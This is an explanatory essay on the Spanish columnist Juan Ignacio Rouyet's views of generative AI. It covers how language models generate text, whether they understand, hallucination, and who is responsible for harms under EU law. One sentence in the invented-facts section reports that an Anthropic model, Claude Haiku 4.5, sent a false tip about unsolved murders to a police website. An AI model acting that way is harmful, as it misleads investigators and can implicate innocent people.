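# Juan Ignacio Rouyet's columns on generative AI and ChatGPT in Spanish media

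## Who Rouyet is, where he writes and what the columns discuss

Juan Ignacio Rouyet is a Spanish computer scientist, consultant and university teacher who writes about artificial intelligence for general readers. He has a doctorate in computer science and telecommunications engineering, but his public work is more about what people should want from AI than how engineers build it. Many more people began to consider that question after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in data.

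DES's *Juan Ignacio Rouyet* (April 2021), a profile on the website of the Digital Enterprise Show, a Spanish technology fair, lists four roles for him. He was director of delivery at Quint, a consultancy, and ran the master's degree in technological entrepreneurship at UNIR (Universidad Internacional de La Rioja), a private, mainly online university. He also wrote for the magazine Digital Biz and was president of the think tank We The Humans. The same affiliations appear in the notes to Rouyet's *Estupidez artificial* (2023), a TEDx talk at Universidad Nebrija in Madrid. His roles may have changed since then.

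The think tank We The Humans promotes debate in society about the use and proper development of AI, and supports organisations that want to develop and adopt an ethics for it, according to *We The Humans*, a partnership notice from the French AI school aivancity. Rouyet's work at Quint, where he helped clients "get along with technology", according to the talk's notes, resembles the second activity. His experience with organisations that buy and install these systems is useful for a columnist. It may also incline a writer towards problems that better use can fix, and away from the question of whether anyone should build a given system at all, although neither profile shows that it had this effect on him.

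### The outlets

According to the two profiles, his writing appears in Digital Biz, which covers digital business, and in esglobal, an online magazine of international affairs. Neither profile mentions The Conversation or gives the title or date of any column. The most reliable sources for his views are therefore the talk and what he has said about his own work. Arguments common in the Spanish press after ChatGPT's release are useful background, but not evidence of what Rouyet argued.

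The Conversation España is one of the main places where Spanish academics explain AI to people outside their field. It is the Spanish edition of a non-profit network that began in Australia in 2011. Researchers and university teachers write the articles, and professional journalists edit them. The author approves the final text before publication, and other media may republish it free of charge if they don't change the wording. Belda Iniesta, Giménez Toledo and colleagues (2023), a group of academics and research managers that included the rector of the University of Oviedo, wrote in *The Conversation* that the site was "un escaparate del conocimiento para todos los públicos" (a shop window of knowledge for every audience).

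*ChatGPT escribe un poema al estilo de Lorca* (Franganillo and Guallar, 2023), a column from the same year, gives an idea of the format. It opens with the writers' request that ChatGPT produce a fully rhymed poem in Spanish in the style of Federico García Lorca, and states almost immediately that the result exposes many weaknesses that machines still have. The writers' names and their posts at the University of Barcelona appear above the text. The column fills about four printed pages.

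One memorable trial and one lesson suit a column's length, but they are weaker evidence of what a system cannot do. A single poem comes from one version of the program on one occasion, and a different request might have produced a better one. Journalistic editing helps with clarity, but other specialists do not examine the method before publication, as they would in peer review, so readers have to rely on the author's expertise and any studies the column links to. A column about the ChatGPT of early 2023 can also be republished unchanged long after OpenAI has replaced the model it describes.

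The Conversation also asks its contributors to declare outside interests. This would matter in Rouyet's case, because his university post makes him eligible to write there but readers would also want to know about his consultancy post.

### Digital humanism

Rouyet calls himself a "digital humanist". In the 2021 profile, he puts this description before his doctorate and says that he works for "a technology with a human dimension". Digital humanism is the view that people should decide what technology is for and judge it by what it does for human life. Academics in Spain also use the term. Fernández Fernández (2021), in *Hacia el Humanismo Digital desde un denominador común para la Cíber Ética*, presents digital humanism as a goal to work towards, starting from what the ethics of computing and the ethics of AI have in common.

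Few people would disagree with the general view that technology should serve human life. Rouyet is more pointed in the DES profile, where he warns that if people do not think about what they want from technology, "machines will do it for us". Taken literally, this means that machines will form wants on our behalf, which is a large claim, and the profile contains no argument for it. A more modest reading is that a recommendation system or a chatbot comes with goals and default settings, and users who never ask what they want from it will end up living with those. On that reading, the people who designed, sold or bought the system make the choice, rather than machines. The profile dates from nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, so Rouyet held this position before chatbots made it topical.

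The notes to the 2023 talk go further and describe his aim as "a technology that makes us better people: kinder, more joyful, more artistic". This is a much higher standard than working safely or pleasing customers. Someone who asked for the Lorca poem and received a passable one in a few seconds has what he wanted, but whether he has become more artistic probably depends on what he does next. He might rewrite the poem and learn something about rhyme, or he might paste it into a birthday card, so the same program could meet Rouyet's standard for one user and not for another.

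That makes the standard difficult to apply to a technology in itself. The standard also doesn't settle who decides what counts as a better person, and a company, a school and a government could each hold firm and incompatible views on that. A defender of digital humanism can reply that this is why public debate is needed, and promoting such debate is half of We The Humans' purpose.

### How ChatGPT produces an answer

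Most popular arguments about ChatGPT, including those over whether it understands anything, start from a description of how it works. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. *¿Qué son los LLM?*, a Spanish-language guide by Fernández, a computational linguist at the University of Amsterdam, introduces such a model as a computer program that human researchers design and that learns to generate text from very large amounts of data. Current models use a type of network called a transformer, the T in GPT.

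The model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. During the first stage of training, the program shows the model the beginning of a passage that somebody has written, and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, while 0.50 gives about 0.69. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process across an enormous body of text.

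To see what the trained model does with a request, suppose the text so far is "El perro duerme en el" ("The dog sleeps on the" or "in the"). The probabilities below are invented, and each noun counts as one token for simplicity.

| Possible next token | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| sofá (sofa) | 0.45 |
| suelo (floor) | 0.30 |
| jardín (garden) | 0.15 |
| coche (car) | 0.04 |
| all other tokens together | 0.06 |

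"Cama" (bed) is missing from the top of the list, although dogs often sleep on beds. It is a feminine noun and would need "la" in front of it. "El cama" hardly ever occurs in Spanish text, so training lowers its probability without a programmer having to write the rule into the model.

The program must now select a token. It could always take the most likely one, which here would be "sofá". Chatbots commonly draw at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities, so "suelo" would come up in about three answers out of ten. This is one reason the same question can get different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.5, the program in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. "Sofá" then rises from 0.45 to about 0.64, while "jardín" falls from 0.15 to about 0.07.

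Suppose the draw gives "sofá". The program adds the word to the text and the model calculates a fresh set of probabilities for whatever follows "El perro duerme en el sofá". If a full stop now has an invented probability of 0.50, the chance of getting exactly "sofá" and then a full stop was 0.45 × 0.50, or 0.225. In general, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated in the light of everything before it:

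P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

A model with only this first training continues text, so it may not answer a question. Given "¿Dónde duerme el perro?" ("Where does the dog sleep?"), it might well continue with "¿Dónde duerme el gato?" ("Where does the cat sleep?"), as a page of language exercises would. OpenAI therefore trained ChatGPT further. People wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Others ranked several answers to the same request, and the developers used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer.

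The standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, again with invented numbers, the formula predicts that a person would choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

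After this later training, ChatGPT still produces text one token at a time, but the probabilities reflect both how a passage from the training data would continue and what people rewarded. In newer models, they also reflect success at tasks that a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems and writing working code. The familiar description of ChatGPT as a program that guesses the likeliest next word is therefore incomplete. Many chatbots can also search the web, and the retrieved pages then become part of the input the model uses to predict its next token.

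The program can complete all these steps without observing a dog. If the user has written that her dog sleeps in the garden, that sentence becomes part of the text and makes "jardín" much more likely. Without that information, the model can still write a grammatically perfect sentence saying that the dog sleeps on a sofa.

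## Whether ChatGPT understands, and what it cannot do

The notes to Rouyet's TEDx talk open with "Parece que la inteligencia artificial es como nosotros" ("It seems that artificial intelligence is like us") and turn at once to ethics. He suggests that we worry about whether AI is ethical when perhaps we should be working out how to be ethical with it. Many others who wrote about ChatGPT in 2023 started from its output, such as a perfect Spanish sentence about a dog on a sofa from a program with no experience of dogs, and concluded that it doesn't understand what it writes.

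Rouyet commits himself to very little with the word "parece", since a resemblance can be deep or superficial. The notes contain no definition of understanding and no example of a machine that lacks it. The title, "Artificial stupidity", doesn't settle the matter either, because it could describe the machines or the people who use them badly. His turn from the machine's ethics to ours fits the people at least as well. If he meant literally his warning in the DES profile that machines will decide what we want from technology, he could hardly claim that they understand nothing.

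The usual argument against understanding is therefore a general one, and Rouyet asserts none of its steps in the talk's notes or the profile. It runs like this:

1. A language model learns only relations between words.
2. Relations between words do not supply meaning.
3. Understanding needs meaning.
4. So a language model does not understand.

In the magazine *Letras Libres*, the linguist Mendívil Giró (2023) presented a definition of ChatGPT that ChatGPT itself had written, and he judged it "esencialmente correcta" (essentially correct). He marvelled that the program "no entiende ni una palabra de lo que dice" (does not understand a word of what it says). He added that it did not know that human beings would read the text, or even what a human being is.

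An article in *Telos*, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, claims that any question requiring comprehension can lead ChatGPT to a false or invented answer. It treats the lack of understanding as a reason to expect bad output, whereas Mendívil Giró grants that the output is good but denies that there is understanding behind it. The article's claim follows from his only if the task is impossible without understanding. That is plainly untrue of some tasks, since a pocket calculator multiplies correctly without understanding anything.

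### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the American philosopher John Searle, makes the best-known case that symbols alone do not carry meaning. Searle was responding to work at Yale by Roger Schank and colleagues, whose programs could take in a short story and answer questions about things it left out. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, most readers would infer that he did not, and a program supplied with facts about restaurants could print the same answer.

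Searle then imagines himself locked in a room with a story and some questions in Chinese, and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. By following the rules for which shapes to hand back in response to others, he gives answers that match a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. He is doing everything a computer would do when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

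Supporters of the "systems reply" say that the man is only a component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scrap paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't know any Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that whatever goes on in a person's head is part of what that person understands, which supporters of the reply deny. On their view, the memorised program would be a second mind that shares his brain. Asking Searle in English whether he understands Chinese wouldn't settle the matter, because he would say no whether or not the second mind existed.

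The "robot reply" is to connect the program to the world, for example with a camera and arms, so that its symbol for "hamburger" has some link to hamburgers. Searle responded that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols, which he would shuffle still without knowing what they meant. Anyone who accepts the robot reply concedes that text alone is not enough. The ChatGPT of November 2022 accepted only text. Later versions also take images and speech, so on this view the case against them is weaker.

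Searle accepted that a machine could think, because he regarded the brain as one. He thought understanding depended on the brain's causal powers, not on any program it runs, but he never described those powers in enough detail for anyone to test a new system for them. The man in his Chinese room gets every answer right, so the argument gives no reason to expect mistakes, and a columnist who uses it to explain ChatGPT's errors has misread it.

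### Parrots, and what is inside the model

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), makes a related argument about language models. It calls them "stochastic" (governed by chance) parrots because they string together pieces of language from their training data according to how likely those pieces are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. The text seems coherent partly because readers automatically imagine somebody who wanted to tell them something, even when there is nobody there.

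The argument rests on the view that people use language to let others know what is going on in their minds. *ChatGPT, do you get what I'm saying?*, an MPI TalkLing article for general readers, takes this view. It opens with ChatGPT's assurance, "Yes, I understand what you are saying". This is not evidence of understanding, since a program trained on human conversation would probably produce that sentence whether it understood or not. A chatbot's denial is not evidence against understanding either, and developers can train a model to give either answer.

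Much of the parrots paper is about other subjects, including the energy large models use and the bias in their training data. Sur's *Inteligencia artificial y cotorreo*, a Spanish-language column ("cotorreo" is parrot-like chatter), repeats some of its figures. Only 9 to 15 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors are women and two thirds of Reddit's users are under 30, so a model that learns from both sites will reproduce some people's outlook more than others'. The column presents this as a point about ChatGPT, but the paper came out some twenty months before ChatGPT did, and its Reddit example concerned GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model.

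The slip also matters for the argument about understanding, because GPT-2 had learned only to continue text, without the training on ranked answers and checkable problems that shaped later models. "Learns only relations between words" is a fair description of GPT-2 but a poorer one of a system from 2026. A defender of the parrot argument can reply that rankings and test scores still don't put a model in contact with an actual dog or sofa.

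Researchers can also look inside a model to see what it has learned. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They trained a second network, easier to interpret, to imitate the model's internal calculations. It uses 30 million "features", patterns of activity, many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as a place or a grammatical role. For a given request, the team traced which features influenced which others, then strengthened or suppressed some of those patterns in the original model to see whether the output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

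In one test, the team asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", they found features for Texas, a word that appeared in neither the request nor the reply. When they swapped in the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, and separate features to select the language of the answer.

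This evidence is limited because the method gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and the cases they describe in detail are the ones that worked. Even so, the study counts against the idea that a model learns only relations between words, if that means which words tend to appear near each other. The Texas pattern's role in the calculation is hard to describe as a fact about neighbouring words.

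Searle could say that a Texas feature is one more symbol in the room and doesn't *mean* Texas, and no experiment of this kind would prove him wrong. The disagreement is about what connects any symbol to the thing it stands for. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) draws on a tradition in the philosophy of language that places this connection largely outside the speaker's head. A schoolgirl in Zaragoza who knows the name "Ulaanbaatar" only from reading still refers to the city when she asks where it is, because she got the name through a chain of users that goes back to people who know the place. If that is enough for her, it may be enough for a model that picked up the name from the same books. But she intends to use the name as other people use it, and whether a model intends anything is no easier to settle than whether it understands.

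Whether understanding requires meaning depends on how understanding is defined. If it is grasping what words mean and refer to, as distinct from using them correctly, then it requires meaning by definition. But many people use the word more loosely. A teacher who says a pupil has understood photosynthesis usually means that the pupil can explain it and apply it to a plant that wasn't in the lesson. By that standard, current models understand a good deal. If a columnist doesn't specify which sense they mean, readers can agree with the column for incompatible reasons.

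The argument as a whole is probably best regarded as unproven. It depends almost entirely on the claim that relations between words cannot supply meaning, which philosophers disputed long before chatbots existed. Nobody has shown that models understand in the strict sense, either.

### Tests of comprehension

Claims about what ChatGPT will get wrong are easier to check. UABDivulga's *Tu asistente virtual favorito te responde, ¿pero realmente te entiende?* (2025), from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's science magazine, introduced Spanish readers to a comparison of 400 people with seven language models. For the original study, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024), Vittoria Dentella, Evelina Leivada and colleagues wrote short texts with common constructions, asked a comprehension question about each, and repeated the questions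 to see whether the answers stayed the same. Across 26,680 answers, the models as a group did no better than chance and often answered the same question differently when it was repeated, while the people did clearly better.

The researchers took this as a sign that the models do not understand language as people do. That inference is reasonable, but anyone who counts failure on such a test as evidence against understanding must also count a later model's success as evidence for it. The alternative is to hold, as Mendívil Giró does, that good output proves nothing, but then bad output doesn't prove much either.

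The *Telos* article relies on trick questions. One is an old Spanish joke, "¿de qué color es el caballo blanco de Santiago?" ("What colour is Santiago's white horse?"). Another, from the American researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, asks for the gender of the first female US president. ChatGPT failed on both, but they are weak tests whether a model passes or fails. The horse joke is so familiar in Spain that a model could get "white" from its training data without working anything out, and the question about the president has circulated widely since Marcus and Davis used it. A new question with the same structure would be a better test.

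The Lorca poem that Franganillo and Guallar requested in 2023 raises the same difficulty, since it came out badly on one occasion. Rhyme seems hard for a program that produces one token at a time, because a good poet chooses the end of a line before starting it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes, though they had expected it to improvise them. Before the model began the second line of an English couplet, features for possible last words such as "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". An English couplet is very different from a poem by Lorca, but the experiment shows that a model that predicts the next token can still plan ahead.

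### Harder limits, and what happened to them

In March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a much more ambitious prediction, that real understanding cannot arrive while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field of AI. They argued that these programs can describe and predict but cannot explain, because explaining involves saying what could and could not be the case. Their essay, "La falsa promesa de ChatGPT" ("The false promise of ChatGPT"), first appeared in English in the *New York Times*, and the Spanish text opens Fundéu Argentina's dossier on AI in journalism, *La inteligencia artificial en el periodismo y los medios*.

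As evidence from grammar, they offered the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", in which John is the person nobody can talk to. They suggested that a program might take it to mean that John won't talk to somebody or other, by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where the shorter sentence does mean that John ate something or other. Readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT soon reported that it could explain the difference. Another claim in the essay is that such programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered English text in ways no human language follows, for instance by shuffling the words or placing a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb, and trained GPT-2 models on the results. The models learned the impossible languages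 less well than ordinary English.

Mathematics is a tougher test of whether such systems can deal with what is impossible. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, says that certain zeros of a particular function all lie on one line. Proving it requires showing that none of them can lie anywhere else. The newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude on 20 November 2026. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

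Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof does not show what Claude would have done alone, although the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof refutes any prediction that a system built on a language model could not contribute to deep and original mathematics, but it does not refute Searle's position. Lean checks a proof by applying rules to symbols, much as the man in Searle's Chinese room does, and nobody supposes that Lean understands prime numbers. Finding the proof was vastly harder than checking it, but a follower of Searle would say that the two tasks differ in difficulty and not in kind.

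Another common claim is that models can only recombine what is in their training data, and so will fail when they meet something new. The ARC-AGI-3 test addresses this fairly directly by putting a system into small game-like environments without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. That month, there was excellent evidence that AI could not cope with an unfamiliar game.

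The evidence held for about eight months. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version of the test and 100 per cent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard version, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026). Astra's two scores differ by nearly 30 points, so some of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the software around it. A writer who tries a chatbot at home cannot tell the two apart.

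### Invented facts

The *Telos* article's complaint about made-up answers has held up better. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including Spain's RTVE, assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20 per cent.

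It's tempting to put this down to a lack of understanding, but there is a more specific explanation. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, pointed to the way developers mark their models' work. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses can only gain by it, as can a student in an exam with the same rules. Kalai and colleagues proposed announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

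*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, an error loses three points. A model with 50 per cent confidence would lose one point on average by answering, so it would score better by responding "I don't know".

OpenAI's comparison of two of its models, published alongside the paper, suggests how much this matters. On a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 52 per cent. Its error rate was almost two thirds lower although it was no better informed, so a lack of understanding alone probably doesn't explain why models invent answers.

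Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fits this account. By default, the model declined questions about people, but features that respond to familiar names switched this default off. Some made-up answers seemed to occur when a name was familiar enough to switch it off but the model had no facts about the person.

All these figures come from systems that their makers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to the rate in late 2026. The problem had not gone away by then. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that in July another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

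## Who answers for decisions made with AI, and where the risk lies

In the notes to the TEDx talk, Rouyet observes that the ethics of AI "nos preocupa" (worries us), when perhaps we should "ocuparnos" (busy ourselves) with our own ethics. The advice is sensible, but much depends on who "we" are. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website and a passenger who asks it about a refund both belong to that "we", but they can do very different things about a wrong answer.

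Rouyet comes closest to saying who is responsible in a remark about a painting. El Comercio, an Ecuadorian newspaper, quoted him in an undated article on the risks of AI. The article is probably from 2022 or 2023, since it mentions Tesla's planned humanoid robot and treats the EU's AI rules as a proposal. He said the AI behind "The Next Rembrandt", a portrait that a computer generated in 2016 after its makers had analysed the Dutch painter's work, "no fue creativa, pintó lo que le dijeron" (was not creative, it painted what they told it to). He was talking about creativity, but by the same reasoning, the people who give an AI its instructions should answer for bad results.

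The team specified the subject, a man in his thirties with facial hair, a hat and a collar, but the software worked out the shape of his nose. The remark is therefore truer of the brief than of the face. People specify even less with ChatGPT, since they can type one line and get back a page.

In the same article Rouyet calls AI "muy poderosa" (very powerful) because it learns, and describes its uses as limitless "e insospechados" (and unsuspected). He doesn't go on to argue that nobody can foresee what a learning system will do and so nobody can fairly be blamed for it, though that might seem to follow. He may be right not to argue this, because people choose the uses, and a system can have surprising uses while behaving quite predictably in each of them.

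### Causing harm, deserving blame and paying for it

A worn brake can cause a crash, but nobody holds it morally responsible. A person is morally responsible for something if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it, and most philosophers think this requires some control over what happened and some knowledge of it. Legal liability is the duty to remedy harm, and a person can be liable without having done anything wrong. Under Spain's Civil Code, for example, a dog's keeper must pay for damage the dog does, even if it has escaped, unless the cause was force majeure or the victim's own fault.

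A chatbot can cause harm, but the usual reason for not blaming it is that it doesn't know what it is doing and intends nothing. That reason depends on the disputed argument that language models do not understand, so someone who accepts the looser sense of "understand" could reject it.

Knowledge and intention are not enough for full responsibility. A four-year-old knows many things and has intentions, but adults hold her only partly responsible because she can't yet weigh reasons or govern herself by them. A dog can intend to take a sausage without being fully responsible for taking it. A person who thinks that Claude understands prime numbers can therefore consistently deny that it deserves blame. People who blame someone also expect something of them, such as remorse or a change of conduct. A chatbot will apologise as often as the user likes, but the apology is weak evidence of remorse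 for the same reason that "Yes, I understand" is weak evidence of understanding.

EduCaixa, the education programme of the "la Caixa" Foundation, sees an ethical dimension in language models holding conversations almost indistinguishable from human ones. A customer who gets a fluent apology from a chatbot may well get angry at the program and forget the company that installed it. If she refuses to blame the machine, she has to look for the person responsible, which assumes that there always is one.

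### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias denied this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for faults in the design and the operator for misuse, because each knows enough about the machine to control it. Matthias argued that learning weakens this arrangement. The programmer sets up a process that produces the machine's rules instead of writing them directly, and the machine may keep changing after it is sold. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. In such cases, he wrote, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Society must then give up the machines or accept harms for which it can't justly blame anyone.

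In *¿Son neutros los desarrollos tecnológicos?*, del Carril describes the same difficulty in terms of traditional moral theory, in which one looks for an author who directly or indirectly willed the bad result. Del Carril argues that this approach is inadequate for AI, basing the argument on the difference between natural objects and artefacts, which in del Carril's view became important only with digital technology. Pedro Meseguer, an AI researcher at Spain's national research council, told El Comercio that AI can be neutral like any other technology. If Meseguer is right, looking for a person's intention should usually be enough.

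Many philosophers think Matthias asks for too much foresight. We hold a drunk driver responsible for hitting someone even though he couldn't have known whom he would hit. Similarly, if a company's chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a month and gives a harmful answer in one of every 10,000 (both numbers are invented), the company can't know which customers will suffer, but it should expect about five a month. The chance of a month with none is about 0.7 per cent.

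This reply works well against a careless company but less well against a careful one. If the developers tested the system thoroughly, published the error rate and released it because it did far more good than harm, they are responsible for a reasonable decision to release it, but it is doubtful that anyone is to blame for the fifth customer's loss. People accept that nobody is to blame for a lightning strike, but an AI system, unlike lightning, has a manufacturer who profits from it.

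John Danaher warned in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that when something terrible happens, people want a culprit, and if no one deserves punishment, they may choose a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named the scapegoat's position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, despite having had little control.

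Another answer is for somebody to accept responsibility beforehand. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed that a person of high enough rank could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The public would then know who was responsible, and the officer would have a strong motive to be careful. It is less clear that a promise can make somebody *deserve* blame for an act they could neither foresee nor prevent.

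Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that "responsibility" covers several problems. One is having no one to blame. Others concern people's ability to explain a decision to those it affects or to the public. Another is "active responsibility", the duty to notice what a system might do and prevent it. Rouyet's "ocuparnos" fits this last sense because it concerns what to do from now on, while Matthias was asking whom to blame afterwards. Someone can hold both that people must take every care with AI and that some harms will still have no culprit.

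### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled this out. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund, but Air Canada refused.

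UABDivulga reports that an Air Canada representative admitted the bot had used "palabras engañosas" (misleading words), and that the airline still argued the bot was responsible for what it said. The second claim slightly overstates the airline's recorded argument, which was that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, inferred that the airline was treating the bot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission".

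Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which required that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the company had to take reasonable care that the chatbot's information was accurate. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

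The chatbot's sentence helped cause the loss, and whoever ran the site contributed by failing to notice that it contradicted the linked page. The case is much less informative about moral responsibility. Nobody in it lied, and it names no employee whose job was to compare the two texts. Rivers didn't need one, because a company can be held legally careless without anyone deciding which of its staff should feel guilty.

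The small-claims tribunal's ruling in the Air Canada case doesn't settle the problem of the responsibility gap. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt's conversation with the bot took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the bot may well have followed a script. If so, a person wrote the wrong sentence or put it in the wrong place, and Matthias's argument doesn't apply. UABDivulga uses the case to introduce a discussion of whether large language models understand language as people do, but the known facts don't establish that the bot used such a model.

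The airline's implied defence also has a practical flaw, since a chatbot has no money. *Señor IA, su algoritmo me ha condenado injustamente* (2025), an article on the website of the regional government's legal service in Castilla-La Mancha, considers whether an autonomous system could have legal personality and its own assets to pay from. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar idea, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. The company that would otherwise have paid would presumably have to supply the assets, and if it supplied too little, the victim would bear the rest of the loss.

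### Liability without a culprit

The Castilla-La Mancha article argues that the fairest solution for victims is to make a third party strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not it was at fault. It draws an analogy with Spanish law, which makes people answer for others on the grounds that they chose the wrong person, brought them up badly or failed to supervise them. A company could likewise choose an unsuitable chatbot, set it up badly or fail to check what it tells customers. The analogy alone would protect victims less than strict liability, because the Civil Code lets employers and parents escape liability by proving that they took proper care.

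Someone still has to be held responsible. One company may have trained the model, another built a customer-service product on it and a third put that product on its website with its own instructions. Díaz and Mitrani explain in *La responsabilidad por daños causados por el uso de IA* that the number of participants and the unpredictability of the system make it hard to identify who is liable and to reconstruct the chain of causes. They ask whether liability should be strict, fault-based or a hybrid.

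European law now contains some of each. *Who Pays for the Damages Caused by AI?* (Navarro Mendizábal, 2024) traces a movement "from ethics to product liability", and the EU has made roughly that move with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. Matthias excused the manufacturer because of that ability, but under the directive it can count against the manufacturer.

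The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a Spanish passenger in Moffatt's position would have to rely on contract or consumer law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier where AI was involved, but abandoned it in 2025.

The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on the subject, instead imposes duties before any harm occurs. *Síntesis práctica del Reglamento de Inteligencia artificial* (2025) stresses that these duties apply to those who operate AI and put it into use, as well as to those who create it. For high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, the developer must design the product so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the competence, training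 and authority to do it. Authority is probably the most useful of these requirements. An overseer is in Elish's crumple zone if she can't realistically disagree with the system because her manager holds her to ninety seconds per application.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An ordinary airline chatbot would generally not count as high-risk, and its operator's main duty under the Act would be to tell customers they are talking to a machine.

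### The harms Rouyet names

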